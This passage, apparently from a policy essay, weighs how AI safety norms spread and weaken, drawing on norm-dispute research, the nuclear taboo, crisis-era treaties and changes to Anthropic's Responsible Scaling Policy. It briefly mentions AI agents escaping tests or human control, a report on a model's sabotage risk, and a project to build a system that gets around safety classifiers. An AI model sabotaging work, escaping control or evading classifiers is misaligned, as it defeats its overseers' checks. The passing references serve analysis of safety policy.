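By this measure, AI safety norms had spread much further among companies than among governments by the end of 2026. Most leading developers had published a safety framework. But at most nine states had signed the Paris Call, far fewer than the 64 or so that make up a third of the United Nations, and neither of the two most critical states had signed. The content of the norms may also affect how far they spread. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that campaigns succeed most often when they protect vulnerable people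 from bodily harm and the causal chain is short. By that reasoning, a norm about chatbots and children is more likely to spread than one about the thresholds in a safety framework.

### Why wide acceptance does not end the argument

The political scientist Antje Wiener argues that norms remain open to dispute however many people accept them, and rejects the view that people eventually stop discussing them. In *Norm internalisation revisited*, García Iommi (2019) uses Wiener's theory to revise the third stage of the life cycle. The people a norm concerns can still argue about what it requires even when it has legal force, social recognition and their support, so acceptance does not make compliance automatic. García Iommi also adds a fourth stage, regression, in which a norm becomes obsolete, changes or gives way to another.

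García Iommi tests this on the ban on torture, which seemed as settled as any norm. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials argued that the methods their interrogators wanted to use were not torture, rather than arguing that torture was acceptable.

Disputes of this sort are hard to prevent because nobody can foresee every case when writing a rule. Stimmer gives the example of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose drafters did not know that the internet would let governments monitor large numbers of people abroad. People can therefore disagree about whether the right to privacy protects those being monitored. Negotiators may also need vague wording to reach any agreement. The Paris Call's loosely worded promise of outside evaluation may be an example, and its signatories can expect to argue later about when evaluation is appropriate.

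Wiener thinks that arguing over a norm can strengthen it if the people it affects can take part, because they are then more likely to see it as legitimate. Others worry that if a norm's meaning is always open, powerful states will choose the meaning that suits them. There are examples to support both views, which has led researchers to ask what kind of dispute weakens norms.

### Disputes about application and disputes about validity

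In *Things we lost in the fire* (2013), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish two kinds of dispute over norms. In an application dispute, the parties accept a norm but disagree over whether or how it applies to a case. In a validity dispute, they disagree over whether the norm is right or should exist. A developer that says its new model is too small an update to need fresh tests is disputing application. If it says that testing before release is a waste of time, it is disputing validity. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that an application dispute leaves the norm unquestioned, whereas a validity dispute that persists often weakens it.

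One reason is that people who argue about how a norm applies have to use the norm to make their case. A developer that says its update is too small to need testing implies that a large update would need it, and critics can hold the developer to that next time. Stimmer describes how even powerful states can become trapped this way by interpretations they once promoted. If a developer rejects testing altogether, its critics have no such commitment to cite.

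*Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms*, an essay on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, argues that even outright rejection can help to stabilise a norm. Governments almost always explain why they reject a norm, and the explanation, like an excuse for a breach, confirms that the norm exists. It also gives the norm a definite meaning. Authoritarian great powers attack human rights norms because they cannot simply ignore them. This is a good reason not to treat every attack as a sign of decline. But it shows only that the norm still mattered when the attack began, whereas Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's claim concerns what happens after years of attacks.

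### Six norms under attack

Ten years later, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and three colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale in *International Norm Disputes* (2023). They compared four contemporary norms with two historical practices that governments once accepted as legitimate.

| Case | What the norm required or allowed | A challenge to it |
|---|---|---|
| Torture prohibition | No torture in any circumstances | American officials defined torture narrowly after 2001 |
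| Responsibility to protect | States protect their people from atrocities, and other states act if they fail | Russia and others said that NATO went beyond protecting civilians in Libya in 2011 |
| Duty to prosecute | Courts try those responsible for the gravest crimes, including heads of state | African governments objected when the International Criminal Court pursued sitting African leaders |
| Whaling moratorium | No commercial whaling | Japan argued for hunting plentiful species and left the whaling commission in 2019 |
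| Privateering | Governments could license private ships to seize enemy merchant vessels | European powers agreed to abolish it in 1856 |
| Transatlantic slave trade | Merchants could buy and ship enslaved Africans | Britain banned its own trade in 1807 and pressed other states to do the same |

The researchers studied how the type of dispute affected a norm's robustness, meaning how firmly it continued to hold. They collected data on each case and sorted it into categories (qualitative coding). They found that norms were likely to weaken when challengers disputed the validity of their core claims. Norms stayed robust when challengers disputed only their application, provided that the dispute did not become permanent. If people dispute a norm's application in every case, it eventually gives them little guidance, even if nobody rejects it.

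In the four contemporary cases, whether disputes turned towards validity and weakened norms depended on how fair the challengers thought the procedures of international institutions were. The duty to prosecute is an example. Three of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have never joined the International Criminal Court, yet the Council can refer other countries that have not joined to the Court's prosecutor. African leaders complained that the Court mostly pursued Africans. *Contestation from Within*, which compares their challenge with the American one over torture, found that the African challenge became more radical and spread. Governments have more reason to attack a norm itself, rather than argue about particular cases, once they stop believing that a court will hear them fairly.

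In the two historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered instead. Britain had the world's largest navy when it turned against the slave trade. These cases are also a reminder that some norms ought to weaken. As Finnemore and Sikkink note, slavery depended on a widespread belief that it was appropriate.

This is useful evidence, but it comes from six cases, and the direction of cause is uncertain. A government that has already decided to abandon a norm may then claim that the procedures are unfair, because that sounds better than saying the norm is inconvenient. It is also easy to count the same evidence twice, because when important states declare that a norm is wrong, their declarations are both a validity dispute and a loss of support for the norm. The finding is more informative where the norm also weakens in other ways, such as when third parties stop objecting to breaches.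 Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion*, treat disputes as one of several competing explanations, alongside coercion, stigma, precedent and legalisation.

The difference between the two periods may matter most for AI, because AI developers and governments in 2026 had no common institution whose fairness they could judge, much as states in the early nineteenth century had few. If fair procedures keep a dispute over a case from becoming a rejection of the norm, AI safety norms lack that protection, and their survival may depend more on how powerful their opponents are. Constructivists therefore have a reason to want at least part of a settlement, namely an accepted way to hear disputes.

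### The non-use of nuclear weapons

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although several have fought wars in which one might have helped them. This is the best example supporting the constructivist view, because governments were sometimes strongly tempted to use one and no higher authority could have punished them.

States with nuclear weapons are usually said to have held back from using them because they feared nuclear retaliation. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, accepts that this helps to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other from about the late 1950s. But it cannot explain restraint towards enemies that had no nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them against Iraq in 1991 or in Vietnam, where it dropped conventional bombs equivalent to dozens of Hiroshima bombs. The Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan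 without using them. States without nuclear weapons have also attacked nuclear powers or their forces, as China did in Korea in 1950 and Argentina did in the Falklands in 1982. They may have expected a norm to protect them from a nuclear response.

A government might refrain from using nuclear weapons for material reasons other than fear of retaliation, such as having too few bombs, no suitable targets or an easier way to win. Tannenwald therefore studied what American officials said when they considered using them. If only material factors mattered, the officials should have discussed costs, military usefulness and the risk of a wider war. If a norm also influenced them, some should also have mentioned a prohibition, either as a reason in itself or because other people's opinions constrained them.

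In 1945 there was hardly any sign of a prohibition on using the atomic bomb. Officials who doubted the wisdom of using it had to argue against it, and few people listened. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other deadly explosive. After the war, 80 per cent of Americans surveyed supported its use.

Five years later, officials who wanted to use the bomb had to make the case for it. At the end of November 1950, Chinese troops entered the Korean War in a surprise attack that threatened the American-led forces with disaster. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb the year before but could do little to threaten the United States. America's military chiefs wanted to keep their small atomic stockpile for Europe, saw few useful targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. They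 also cited world opinion as a reason not to use the bomb. A State Department official warned that even if atomic bombing achieved exactly the same military results as conventional bombing, its effect on world opinion would be "vastly different". When President Truman let slip at a press conference that the bomb was under active consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington.

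The Korean case does not cleanly separate the two explanations, since the practical objections might have been enough to explain the restraint. The restraint was also less than firm. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) points out that President Eisenhower's administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the war. But the State Department official's warning is hard to explain in purely material terms, because it predicted different reactions to the same amount of destruction.

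A realist would reply, correctly, that states have an ordinary interest in keeping their allies. But in this case, using the bomb risked losing allies largely because people in allied countries thought it was wrong. The norm had helped to create the interest that the realist cites to explain the restraint. Tannenwald adds that some officials resented the taboo and wanted to get rid of it, but still believed that it constrained them. They had little reason to invent an obstacle to their own preferred policy. She claims that the whole pattern makes no sense without the taboo, which seems right for the wars against opponents without nuclear weapons. She allows for luck and doesn't claim that the taboo explains most of the restraint.

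The taboo's origins also count against the idea that norms simply serve the strongest states. The American government spent decades resisting efforts to ban the use of nuclear weapons. Tannenwald showed in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) that much of the pressure for a ban came from a worldwide peace movement, states without nuclear weapons, and the United Nations. The stalemate between the superpowers helped only from the 1960s, after the taboo had begun to form.

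There has never been a general settlement on the use of nuclear weapons. In 1996 the World Court could not say whether using them would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake, and no nuclear power has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them. But governments made many narrower agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, treaties for nuclear-free zones and promises not to use the weapons against states without them. Tannenwald thinks these agreements increased the number of places where a government would have to defend using nuclear weapons. Nuclear non-use is therefore good evidence that a norm can begin without a settlement, but weaker evidence that it can last for 80 years without institutions to support it.

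AI safety norms also lack the clear threshold that helped the nuclear taboo. Tannenwald calls the taboo a "bright line" norm, because a country has either used a nuclear weapon or it has not, and everyone would know. An AI developer can shorten its tests by a day with each new model. Outsiders might not notice, and even people inside the company might not agree on when it had broken the norm.

### Three statements about AI safety

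Fortune reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 and that the company said it had complied. This was clearly an argument about how the norm applied. OpenAI didn't say that California was wrong to make developers follow their own safety frameworks, and the watchdog relied on the same duty. If the research is right, an occasional dispute like this should do the norm little harm, and a court ruling might clarify what the duty requires.

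President Trump has long argued that regulation would hold back American innovation. His argument concerns the validity of one norm in particular, that governments should bind developers by law. It applies to safety laws in general, so no change to the facts of a particular case would answer it. The audits in his own White House accord suggest that he did not reject every form of checking, so classifying his argument as opposition to AI safety would misidentify the norm in danger.

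OpenAI complained to CBS News that California's lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem its rivals shared. This complaint is harder to classify because the spokesman's words fit two readings. He may have meant that developers should keep control of their experimental agents, but that suing one of them was the wrong way to apply this norm, which would make it an application dispute. Or he may have meant that no laboratory can yet meet such a standard, so it is unreasonable to expect it of anyone, which comes close to a validity dispute.

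They also fit a third reading, which the distinction leaves out. Stimmer separates a norm's frame, the principle someone appeals to, from its claim, the action they say should follow. In her example, Falkland Islanders voted almost unanimously in 2013 to remain a British territory. Britain appealed to self-determination and Argentina to its sovereignty over the islands, so the two were invoking different norms. Similarly, California appeals to a developer's duty to control its systems, while the spokesman may have been appealing to equal treatment. A person can believe in both norms and still have to decide which matters more. Anthropic's argument that a promise to pause should depend on what its rivals do raises the same difficulty, since it sets fairness between competitors against caution.

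In the contemporary cases in *International Norm Disputes*, doubts about fairness came before the more serious challenges, so a company's complaint about unequal treatment deserves attention even if nobody can classify it. The complaint can also be an excuse, and one way to check is to see how the company responds to a rule that covers every laboratory equally. If it accepts the rule, the complaint was about fairness, but if it keeps raising new objections, the dispute has become permanent and the norm may weaken without anyone openly rejecting it.

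## The view that lasting rules are made after wars and crises

The norms against slavery and nuclear weapons took decades to form, but governments have adopted other rules within months of a disaster, after failing for years to agree on them. Some historians and political scientists conclude that lasting rules usually require a war or a crisis. The largest examples are the postwar settlements that Ikenberry studied, but a banking collapse or a reactor fire may produce lasting rules in a single industry.

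### What a shock changes

A shock makes doing nothing look more harmful, which in Fearon's terms gives both sides less reason to hold out for a better deal. It also weakens the people who could block a rule. An industry that has spent years calling a danger remote loses credibility when the danger arrives, and political leaders may stop waiting for its consent. Because leaders then have to act within weeks, they tend to adopt plans already written and give the work to existing bodies.

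The free-market economist Milton Friedman thought his job was to keep unpopular proposals available until politicians needed them. Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Milton Friedman on the Import of Crises* (2023) quotes his remark that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around".

Political scientists call such a shock a focusing event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) adopts Thomas Birkland's definition of a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, that harms a definable place or group or reveals that such harm is possible, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. Public attention soon fades, so the opportunity to change policy is short, and interest groups compete to use it. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that some groups try to widen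 the debate after such an event while others try to contain it.

### A banking collapse, a computer virus and a pandemic

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing in March 2026 for the London think tank Chatham House, make the main case for applying this view to AI. They think that rapid progress on international rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious for governments and companies to ignore. They compare three earlier crises to find out what makes a response work.

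The financial crisis of 2007–08 destroyed more than $2 trillion in asset values and threatened banks in all the major economies at once. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to keep the system running. Governments then made the G20 their main forum for economic policy, replaced the Financial Stability Forum with a stronger Financial Stability Board, and agreed on Basel III, which sets rules on how much capital banks must hold. Most of these reforms built on existing institutions. Poorer countries had suffered too, but had little say in the new rules.

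In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, locking people's files and demanding a ransom. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The new National Cyber Security Centre worked with private companies on the response, largely through informal contacts, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain. Britain later centralised its handling of cyber emergencies.

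The WannaCry attack changed very little internationally, because no institution had the authority or the procedures to respond. Wilkinson and colleagues still credit it with clarifying the norm that states should not attack hospitals and other critical services. But they mention that a UN group of experts had developed norms for cyberspace by 2015, so the attack may only have given governments a reason to repeat what they had already said.

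COVID-19 did far more damage than either and led to the weakest international response. Estimates of excess deaths range from about 19 million to 36 million. Governments quarrelled over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had no power to make them cooperate. WHO members later adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but its commitments on sharing vaccines and paying for preparation are either non-binding or missing.

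Wilkinson and colleagues use these cases to identify four conditions for a successful response. The crisis should harm all the major powers alike, its cause should be clear, suitable institutions should already exist, and someone with accepted authority should be able to decide quickly. They say the response to the financial crisis met all four, while the response to COVID-19 did not.

The conditions are plausible, but three cases cannot establish them, because finance and disease differ in many other ways that could explain the results. The financial reforms have also been less secure than the paper implies. The US Congress passed a strict banking law, the Dodd-Frank Act, in 2010, then relaxed it for medium-sized banks in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, which had benefited from the change, failed in 2023.

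An AI crisis could easily resemble COVID-19. Companies hold most of the evidence about what their models do, so governments might not agree on what went wrong. If the accident happened in one country's laboratory, a rival government might treat it as a chance to catch up rather than a shared danger.

### From the Cuban missile crisis to the hotline and the test ban

The nuclear record is longer, so it gives a better idea of how rules fare once fear has faded. Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency* (2013) reports that a message from Khrushchev took more than 12 hours to process during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On 12 December the United States proposed a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, and the two governments signed an agreement on 20 June. Miller (2020) calls the agreement the first exception to the Cold War stalemate in arms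 control.

The economist Thomas Schelling and others had already suggested such a link, so the idea was available when the crisis came. Leaders used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. It has outlasted the Soviet Union, and its operators have replaced the original teletype machines, first with fax and then with secure email. It probably helped that the agreement didn't require either side to give up a weapon or admit an inspector.

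The test ban treaty of 1963 rested on much more preparation. In 1958 scientists from both blocs worked out how a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect nuclear tests. Diplomats from the three nuclear powers then held 353 meetings before the Soviet Union walked out in January 1962, by the count in Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. In 1959, 1961 and 1962 the United States raised the possibility of a limited ban that would leave out underground tests (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

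The missile crisis gave the American and Soviet governments a reason to calm public fears. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he would now accept two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted more, and the two sides still could not agree on a full ban. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003), Khrushchev changed his mind on 2 July 1963 and accepted a limited ban because it avoided the problem of inspections. Negotiators completed the text in ten days that month, and the two governments and Britain signed it on 5 August.

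The crisis left the dispute over inspections unsettled, but it made both sides willing to accept a ban on atmospheric tests, which did not depend on inspections. That ban has lasted. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere, although France continued until 1974 and China until 1980.

The treaty did little to slow the arms race. Kennedy had won his military chiefs' support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests, and underground testing continued for three more decades. Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty also reduced public pressure for a full ban, because it ended the most visible tests. Governments completed a comprehensive treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

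### From India's nuclear test to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in what it called a peaceful experiment. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The exporters could see that their sales had helped India build a bomb.

Some of them had been working on export rules since 1971. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to sell nuclear material and equipment only under international safeguards, and a committee led by the Swiss official Claude Zangger was drawing up a list of the goods this covered, which it published later in 1974. But France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty and did not sit on the committee.

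In 1975 seven states that exported nuclear technology, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. The group, which became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, grew to 15 members and published its guidelines in 1978. Members agreed to require buyers to accept safeguards and promise not to make nuclear explosives, and to be cautious about selling technology that can produce material for bombs. The group is not based on a treaty and cannot punish a member.

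The group then held no other full meeting until 1991. That year inspectors discovered how far Iraq had advanced a secret weapons programme, partly by buying industrial equipment that the guidelines did not cover. In 1992 the members extended their controls to such equipment and agreed to make major nuclear sales only to the recognised nuclear powers and to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

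In 2008, at American urging, the members exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, from that last requirement. This is the group's best-known exception. China has also built reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. China says it agreed to build them before it joined the group in 2004. The group now has 48 members, and most of them still follow the guidelines most of the time. This is fair evidence that an informal norm can last for half a century, but also that members will make exceptions for an important partner.

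### From Chernobyl to a duty to warn

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the radiation. Five months later, on 26 September, governments adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. One requires a state to notify others of an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. The other sets out how states can ask for help and offer it.

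They could move this fast because the agency had already issued voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the mid-1980s, a few years after the smaller accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. After Chernobyl, experts spent about four weeks that summer turning the guidelines into treaty text. Wilkinson and colleagues also credit the agency with providing a place to negotiate.

Most states with nuclear power have joined both conventions, and Japan reported to the agency during the Fukushima disaster of 2011. But the notification convention relies on states to admit accidents on their own territory. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and other governments could not force it to explain. The convention also lets states choose whether to report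 accidents involving nuclear weapons.

These agreements fit the pattern Downs and colleagues describe. Governments quickly agreed on a hotline and a duty to warn, which required little of them. The suppliers' guidelines could cost members sales and took almost four years, and members later made an exception. A full test ban would have required much more, and even the most frightening crisis of the Cold War did not produce one. A crisis seems to help governments agree to a rule they were already close to accepting. These cases are much weaker evidence that a crisis would lead governments to accept deep limits on AI development.

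### What the success stories leave out

The nuclear cases are all flawed evidence because people remember them because a rule followed. To know whether crises produce rules, a researcher would also have to count the crises that no rule followed, and compare both groups with the rules governments made in quiet times. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 kept weapons off the continent, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, though there had been no disaster in either place.

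*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) makes a comparison of this kind for floods, storms and other natural hazards. Between 2007 and 2015, 85 countries rated their own progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each country's change in score with the number and severity of its disasters, relative to its own past.

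Disasters made almost no difference to how much countries improved. If anything, countries with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual improved slightly less. But 63 of the 85 countries reported some improvement, so anyone who looked for reform in a country after a disaster would probably have found it, even if the disaster hadn't caused it.

Crises may still matter despite this result. Governments may rate their own work too generously. The study also covers national policy, and many of its disasters were too small to unsettle a government. For example, Australia counted as unusually hard hit with 21 deaths. Chile and Japan both had disasters that were severe by their own historical standards, but Chile's score rose sharply while Japan's hardly changed. Nohrstedt and colleagues suggest studying such pairs to find out why they differ.

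The test ban negotiations allow a closer comparison, because the same governments were discussing the same subject during three crises. By the spring of 1960 they had narrowed their differences to the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and the chance of agreement at that month's Paris summit disappeared. The Berlin crisis of 1961 coincided with the end of the testing moratorium, and only the missile crisis led to a treaty.

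The most likely explanation is that the missile crisis frightened both sides in the same way, whereas the U-2 flight confirmed Soviet suspicions that the Americans wanted to spy. This supports the idea that shared harm matters. It also means that talks close to succeeding could end if one power stole another's model or used AI in an attack on it.

DeLeo and colleagues add that many disasters fail to change what governments discuss, let alone what they do. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. By contrast, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that isolated events tend to have little effect, and that change comes as experience of a problem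 accumulates. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl fit that finding, since the guidelines followed the first accident and the treaties followed the second.

### Broken norms and rules for the last disaster

Crises can also harm norms that people thought were secure, as the dispute over torture after September 2001 showed. Jean Monnet, one of the founders of European integration, predicted that Europe would be "forged in crises". In *How a Conversation Between EU Studies and Critical-Constructivist IR Norm Research ...*, Speyer and Stockmann think it is too simple to sort crises into those that build the European Union and those that destroy it. The pandemic and Russia's war on Ukraine, for example, revived norms about secure energy supplies at the expense of climate neutrality, just as the Union was giving climate neutrality more weight.

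A crisis could also weaken AI safety norms. After a large cyberattack carried out with an AI system, a government might decide that it needed a more powerful system for defence and tell developers to shorten their tests. Officials would be acting on the widely accepted norm that a state should protect its citizens, but they would weaken the norm of testing before release.

Even when a crisis leads to new safety rules, they may be the wrong ones. After the attacks of 2001, aviation authorities required airliners to have cockpit doors strong enough to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The rule meant to protect pilots from attackers in the cabin had made it harder to stop a pilot who was himself the attacker. The doors may still have been worth having, but a slower inquiry might have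 given more thought to the danger from pilots.

A law rushed through after an AI agent escaped from a test might set detailed standards for test environments but do nothing about people who use released models to commit fraud. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law does not prove anyone has learned from a disaster, since it may only send more money to existing programmes.

### Whether to prepare for the aftermath or seek agreement now

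Leicht accepts that rules made in a crisis can be bad but still thinks international AI policy should concentrate on them. He would move most of the effort from seeking agreements before powerful AI arrives to preparing for what governments will do afterwards. He argues that governments lack incentives to agree now and keep changing their minds about what AI is. A compromise on consumer protection may be worth little once heads of government see AI as a matter of security or jobs. The EU's AI Act nearly failed for this reason when AI became a prominent political issue partway through the negotiations.

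He expects narrow deals reached at late-night summits, in response to events such as an AI-assisted disease outbreak or the spread of a dangerous system to a hostile state. His model is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and had Chinese and Russian support. He admits that it did not last; the United States withdrew in 2018. His example of what to avoid is the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators pushed experts aside because the public wanted to punish Germany.

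To improve the odds, Leicht wants people to write short proposals that ministers can adopt in pieces. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly recommend that governments agree in advance on a draft's scope and main duties, leave other parts adjustable to suit the crisis, and rely on existing enforcement bodies. They would also give national AI institutes formal emergency powers, under conditions set beforehand. Their example of a ready draft is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of greenhouse gases. American officials had prepared a text years earlier. No sudden disaster preceded the amendment's adoption, so it shows the value of having a draft ready more than the value of a crisis.

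The most serious objection to waiting is that the first AI disaster could be too large to learn from. Banks, reactors and airlines became safer partly because their failures left survivors and working governments to write the rules. If an AI system helped to cause a pandemic worse than COVID-19, or permanently escaped human control, better draft rules would be of little use.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80 per cent chance that a smaller incident comes before any catastrophe, and a 25 per cent chance that governments respond to it with adequate rules. Waiting would then succeed 20 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.25). If preparation doubled the chance of an adequate response, the figure would rise to 40 per cent. Even perfect preparation could not raise it above 80 per cent, because preparation does not affect whether the smaller incident comes first.

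Developers have already had smaller warnings, including the agent incidents of 2026, which weakens the objection. But warnings help only if people take them seriously. Leicht himself thinks a "wake-up call" becomes less likely as policymakers get used to progress in AI, and officials who have seen several minor incidents end without lasting damage may conclude that the next one will too.

The choice between the two approaches is also less sharp than he suggests. If early talks had a 10 per cent chance of success and did no harm when they failed, adding them to good preparation would raise the overall chance in the example from 40 to 46 per cent. They might raise it further, because failed talks can supply the drafts. The negotiators of 1963 needed only ten days in Moscow because they had learned from nearly five years of argument which clause the other side would refuse.

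## Whether developers keep costly promises when rivals do not

Governments have not agreed on when a developer must stop work on a dangerous model, and California's law lets developers set their own limits. For now, restraint depends largely on what companies promise and whether they keep those promises when doing so is costly. Anthropic's promise to pause is the best test so far. The company made the promise in 2023, when keeping it required little, and withdrew it in February 2026, when its models were approaching thresholds that would have made it costly to keep.

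### The promise to pause and its escape clause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy consisted largely of "if-then" commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If Anthropic could not apply them in time, it would pause development and release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

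The promise had an escape clause from the beginning, and Williams and Freund trace how it changed. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and more powerful AI would help stop it. Version 2, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act.

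This was a large change because imminent catastrophes are rare, while competitors with weaker safeguards are normal in any industry. From then on, Anthropic's promise was a conditional commitment, which binds only if others do the same. Many people missed this because the clause was in a footnote. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that it had bound itself to pause, and failed to correct that impression.

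The policy did affect what Anthropic did while it was in force. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to develop better classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company needed these classifiers for ASL-3 and put them into use in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but the classifiers exist and some competitors have adopted similar ones. Also in May 2025, Anthropic made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by excluding theft by sophisticated insiders. Its reason, given in the change log of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that few employees could steal a model, whereas one flaw in the safeguards could let large numbers of users misuse it.

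### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It changed what Anthropic would do about more dangerous models in future, but did not remove any safeguard already in use.

| What Anthropic did | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Dropped | The promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable; required safeguards for two levels beyond current models; a threshold for AI that can do an entry-level researcher's work, with a promise to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risks |
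| Kept, whatever rivals do | ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons |
| Turned into recommendations for the whole industry | Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model; a "strong argument" at each threshold that catastrophic harm has not become much more likely |
| Added | A Risk Report every three to six months; a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals; promises that depend on what competitors do |

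Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may no longer think these risks are likely to lead to catastrophe.

Anthropic in effect no longer has a duty to stop, but it must explain why it is continuing. Its Risk Reports cover the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic has to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models make its own contribution to that risk small. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, the report needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the company's directors.

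Anthropic's promises about competitors cover three situations. If it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions, and delay if necessary. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

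Anthropic promises to delay only if it is well ahead or if all its close competitors are careful. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless competitor, the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. It says only that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026 but did not restore the promise to pause. Version 3.2 strengthened outside checks by letting the Trust demand an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 probably weakened the policy by redefining "highly capable". A model now meets that description if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. For example, if computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a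 year, doubling the pace would make that 81-fold.

In version 3.4 Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress does not meet the second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, which is a reasonable aim. But the promises to delay and the only automatic requirement for external review both depend on this threshold, so a narrower definition could postpone them all.

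### Distorted judgement or a broken promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0: it was unclear when a model had crossed a threshold, the American government had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest safety levels alone. Its example of an unclear threshold is biology. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available before such trials end.

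Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, makes the stronger argument that rigid promises distort the assessments they depend on. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds might have stopped Anthropic's work for years, so everyone involved had a reason to find that it had not. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. One such goal was to build a system that could find ways around Anthropic's classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounties. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists it as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

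Karnofsky also argues that pausing alone would do little good. As long as the evidence is ambiguous, a company that stopped would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. He thinks a pause might be right in some future circumstances but that nobody can define them well enough to promise a pause now.

The timing supports both Karnofsky and his critics. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic then abolished the threshold in version 3.0. Karnofsky could say that the old rule was forcing staff to make judgements the evidence did not support, while a critic could say that Anthropic removed the rule just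 before it might have applied. In Anthropic's favour, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had decided the model was below the threshold.

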